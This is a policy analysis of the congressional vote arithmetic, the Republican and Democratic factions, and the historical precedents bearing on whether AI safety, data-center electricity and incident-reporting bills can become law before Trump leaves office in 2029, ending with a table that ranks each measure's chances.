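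Of the Democrats' plans, those on electricity costs have the best claim to popular support, because they address both the cost of living and the opposition to data centers. Local bans cannot protect residents from higher electricity costs. Granville, Ohio, banned data centers, but if a developer moves its project from there to another town served by PJM, the regional grid operator, Granville's households avoid the noise and still pay more for capacity. Voters who wanted lower bills as well as quiet will need rules from PJM, federal regulators or Congress.

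## Whether any of these bills can become law before 2029

President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The 120th Congress ends on 3 January 2029, 17 days before Trump leaves office, so every Democratic bill needs either his consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### The votes a bill needs

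On the morning after the election, Hashim projected that Democrats could end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. The Senate figure was right, and the final House figure will be within one seat of his.

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
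| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Ending debate takes 60 votes even when some senators are absent. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If only 95 senators voted, as on the permitting bill in November, 64 votes would be enough to override.

The figures in the table hold only if Democrats all vote together. Eight of the nine Senate seats they gained are in states that Trump carried in 2024. If a new senator from Kansas or Mississippi opposed a bill, its supporters would need a fifth Republican to end debate and a twelfth to override a veto.

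The veto is a bigger obstacle than the 60-vote rule. Democrats could abolish that rule with a simple majority, but this would gain them little before 2029. A bill with the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto would already have more than 60, and a bill that Trump was willing to sign would probably attract four Republicans anyway. Democrats could also tax data centers through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Trump could veto the tax. They couldn't use reconciliation to require tests of AI models.

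### Which Republicans might help

The most important is John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. In September he said of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Trump saw no role for Congress on AI, but nine days later Thune said that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune knows Trump's views better than most people, but he had a reason to sound hopeful while his party was negotiating.

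Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would have made developers of the most powerful models assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. They also discussed a role for federal courts, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026).

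The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that there was no agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The talks may also need a new lead Democrat in January, because Klobuchar ran for governor of Minnesota in 2026.

Twenty-six House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. They plan to propose and endorse bills, and to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members soon after an incident. Whitesides said that most other House groups either educate members or write bills within one party (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

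Seven of the caucus's members are Republicans, about a quarter of the 28 to 30 needed to override a veto. Joining a caucus is also a much smaller commitment than voting against a president of one's own party. Celeste Maloy has taken a bigger risk by sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three testing bills that still has a Republican sponsor.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley has joined Democrats on several AI bills. In September, he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on one of their bills, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But by early December, no Republican senator had sponsored or cosponsored any of the three testing bills.

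House Republican leaders were less willing than Thune. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Trump's opposition was one reason agreement was so hard to reach that month, judging by Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

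### Divisions among Democrats

Three days after the election, Irwin and colleagues described several Democratic camps on AI. Progressives, led on AI by Bernie Sanders, favor moratoria and worker protections, such as a tax plan that Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed in August. Business-friendly moderates prefer milder versions of the same ideas. They would let construction continue but ask data-center developers to sign agreements that benefit the local community, and they would slow advanced AI rather than ban it.

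Other Democrats would start with measures that most members already accept, such as making California's and New York's disclosure rules federal law and limiting addictive features aimed at children. Members close to AI safety groups want independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports. Many newly elected Democrats have not yet decided which approach to support.

One party insider told Irwin, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." But the camps overlap. Jacobs worked with Casar on the tax plan and with a Republican on the SAFE AI Act.

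The moderates are probably too few to defeat a bill in the House on their own, but the Congressional Progressive Caucus had more than 90 members in the outgoing Congress. If 60 progressives rejected a bill as too weak, the other 200 Democrats would need 18 Republican votes to pass it, which should be easy to get if Trump supported the bill. They would need 90 to override his veto. Democratic divisions would therefore do little harm to a compromise with Trump but would make an override nearly impossible.

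### A bill that Trump accepts

Trump would sign a bill only if he thought it helped him more than a fight over it would. He has signed laws that technology companies once opposed. In April 2018, after a Senate investigation of Backpage, he signed FOSTA, which exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution for facilitating sex trafficking. Technology companies fought the bill until their main trade group accepted an amended version in late 2017, and the Senate passed it 97 to 2.

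An AI bill could follow the same course in 2027, with committees publishing their findings and companies dropping their opposition. Anthropic and OpenAI have already asked for mandatory rules. But FOSTA concerned sex trafficking and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 concerned intimate images published without consent, and few politicians wanted to be seen opposing either law. Neither law also required companies to get government approval before releasing a product.

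Trump would find it easiest to sign a bill giving legal force to the September accord between the White House and six AI companies, which he could present as his own achievement. Democrats could then try to add incident reports and penalties. A bill would also become law without Trump's signature if he took no action for ten days while Congress was in session.

Democrats will have bargaining power because, as Franzen pointed out, their majority lets them block the president's nominees and strengthens their position in spending negotiations. It is unclear whether they would use that power for an AI bill rather than for health care or immigration.

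### Overriding a veto

An override would need a bill so popular that a quarter of Republican senators feared voting against it. The best precedent is the Cable Act of 1992, which let regulators limit the price of cable television. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it a month before an election. Congress overrode the veto by 74 votes to 25 in the Senate and 308 to 114 in the House, the only time it overrode him. Democrats' majorities in 1992 were about as large as they will be in 2027.

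The Cable Act promised voters lower monthly bills, so it resembles the Democrats' electricity bills much more than their testing bills. Republicans who had just seen colleagues lose their seats over the cost of living might vote to override a veto of an electricity bill, but there is little sign that 11 Republican senators would defy Trump over who evaluates AI models.

### Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill

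The annual defense bill has carried AI measures before. The bill for fiscal 2021 included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, so the AI act became law.

That measure had few opponents. Negotiators on a defense bill usually drop anything that might sink it, as they did in 2025 with the plan to override state AI laws. A duty to report incidents might survive, since it would help the government protect its own networks, but a licensing system probably would not. This route is slow because the next defense bill that Democrats control will most likely pass in December 2027.

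Other must-pass bills can move faster. On 5 March 2024, House members introduced a bill to force the sale of the video app TikTok. Congress attached it to a foreign aid package, and President Joe Biden signed it 50 days after it was introduced. But in 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law.

He could treat an AI law he did not want the same way. All three testing bills rely on his Secretary of Commerce to act. A liability law would be harder to neglect, because victims could sue without waiting for the administration.

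### A deal before January

The outgoing Congress would need to agree on a bill within about four weeks. Trump has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If one reaches him after 22 December, the 119th Congress will end before the ten days do, and he can kill the bill by not signing it, with no chance for Congress to override him.

In December 2018, weeks after Democrats had won the House, the outgoing Republican Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act, and Trump signed it. The act organized and funded quantum computing research and imposed no duties on companies. Safety rules would be much harder to pass in a few weeks in December. Democrats also have good reason to wait until January, when they will have nine more Senate seats.

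The permitting bill is the exception, because the Senate has passed it and the White House supports it. Its 62 votes came from 48 Republicans and 14 Democrats, but only 44 Republicans will sit in the next Senate, so its supporters have reason to hurry. If all 44 voted for the same text and Democratic support stayed at 14, it would get 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed to end debate. Martin Heinrich would probably have to offer Democrats stronger protection for ratepayers to pass it again.

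### Action after a serious incident

The break-ins of summer 2026 were not enough to produce a law. An incident would probably have to hurt many people, or cut off something they rely on, before it changed Republican votes. Investigators would also have to trace it to an AI system fairly quickly.

Congress did pass a law after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, when ransomware led the company to shut down a pipeline that supplied much of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers queued for gasoline. Lawmakers tried and failed to include a reporting requirement for such attacks in that year's defense bill, then attached it to a government funding bill in March 2022. The law gave companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident but left the details to an agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

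Even after a shocking event, a fairly modest reporting duty took ten months to pass and more than three years to put into practice. Congress could act faster on AI if it had a finished text ready, and the new caucus could help by briefing members in the first days. But Trump might respond without Congress, as his administration did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. If that seemed to work, Congress would face less pressure to pass a law.

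### What forecasters expect

Hashim is the most optimistic. He expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump could sign it. He bases this on the size of the majorities and on his expectation that defeat will embolden Republicans against Trump and make Trump doubt his closest advisers. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

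The companies have since moved roughly as he predicted. On 30 November, both Dario Amodei and OpenAI's leaders called for limits on advanced AI. The evidence on Republicans is weaker. One month after the election, fewer than four Republican senators had come forward, and Trump's administration was still setting voluntary deadlines in December. The timing looks doubtful too, because the Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days is mostly about the cost of living, and the TikTok bill moved quickly only because the president wanted it.

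Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, is more cautious. After 2016 many lawmakers wanted to regulate social media, but Congress never passed significant rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. Newton sees three ways for Democrats to repeat that failure, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). They could fail to agree on what "safe" AI means, have no fallback if a filibuster or veto stops them, or work in isolation from one another. The more than 800 local groups fighting data centers rarely speak to the parents of children harmed by chatbots or to the PACs that support AI safety.

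An episode from 2022 strengthens the analogy behind this forecast. In July of that year, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Democrats held both chambers and the White House, yet the bill never reached the House floor. Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement too weak, and California's Democrats objected that it would override their state's law. Cantwell and Frank Pallone, the bill's lead sponsor, will probably chair the same two committees in 2027.

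The analogy with social media is weaker in one respect, because leading AI companies have said roughly what social media companies never told Congress, that their own products might escape human control. These warnings make it harder for Republicans to dismiss new rules as an attack on business.

Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails, which suggests that she would rather compromise with Trump than wait for a better bill under his successor. If most Democrats prefer to wait, Newton's forecast is more likely to come true.

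### Which measures are most likely to pass

The table ranks the measures by their chance of becoming law before the 120th Congress ends. The order is more reliable than the labels.

| Measure and version | In its favor | Against it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electricity users pay the grid costs they add (permitting bill, as the Senate passed it in November 2026, or a successor) | 62 Senate votes and White House support | Many Democrats want stronger terms | Likely |
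| Developers report serious incidents to the government (AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the 119th Congress, or similar) | A Republican sponsor; large developers already report to California | Could get caught up in the dispute over state laws | About even |
| The government can shut down a dangerous model (AI Kill Switch Act, 2026, or the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act's December draft) | Sponsors from both parties | Many Democrats distrust the officials who would use the power | Somewhat below even |
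| Private verifiers examine the largest developers (FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026) | Companies have accepted outside audits in principle | Lost its Republican sponsor | Possible |
| Developers pay for AI agents' hacking if they were at fault (AI Agent Accountability Act, as announced in September 2026) | Hawley sponsors it | The administration thinks existing law is enough | Possible |
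| Government tests or a license before release (SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft; MONITOR Act, December 2026) | Maloy sponsors the SAFE AI Act | Trump opposes mandatory rules | Unlikely |
| Developers pay even if they took reasonable care (CLAIM Act, October 2026 draft) | Victims can enforce it themselves | No Republican sponsor; companies will resist | Unlikely |
| A halt to data-center construction, self-improving AI or superintelligence (2026 bills) | Strong support among progressives | Leaders of both parties oppose a halt to construction; Trump opposes a ban on superintelligence | Very unlikely |

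Electricity costs come first because they are the only subject on which a bill has passed the Senate with the president's support. In September, a weak measure on electricity was the only AI legislation that Congress could plausibly pass before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). It then fell three votes short, so even a bill that seems likely to pass may fail. Greg Landsman of Ohio wants to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one "mega" bill, Broadband Breakfast reported on 3 December. A combined bill gives more members a reason to vote for it and opponents more to attack.

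The emergency power ranks above outside testing because a statute would give Trump firmer legal ground for orders like the June letter to Anthropic. Democrats would have to decide whether to trust his Commerce Secretary with that power in return for hearings, deadlines and court review.

A large enough AI incident could considerably improve the testing bills' chances of becoming law. It would help the data-center moratorium less, because stopping construction would not make the models already in use any safer.
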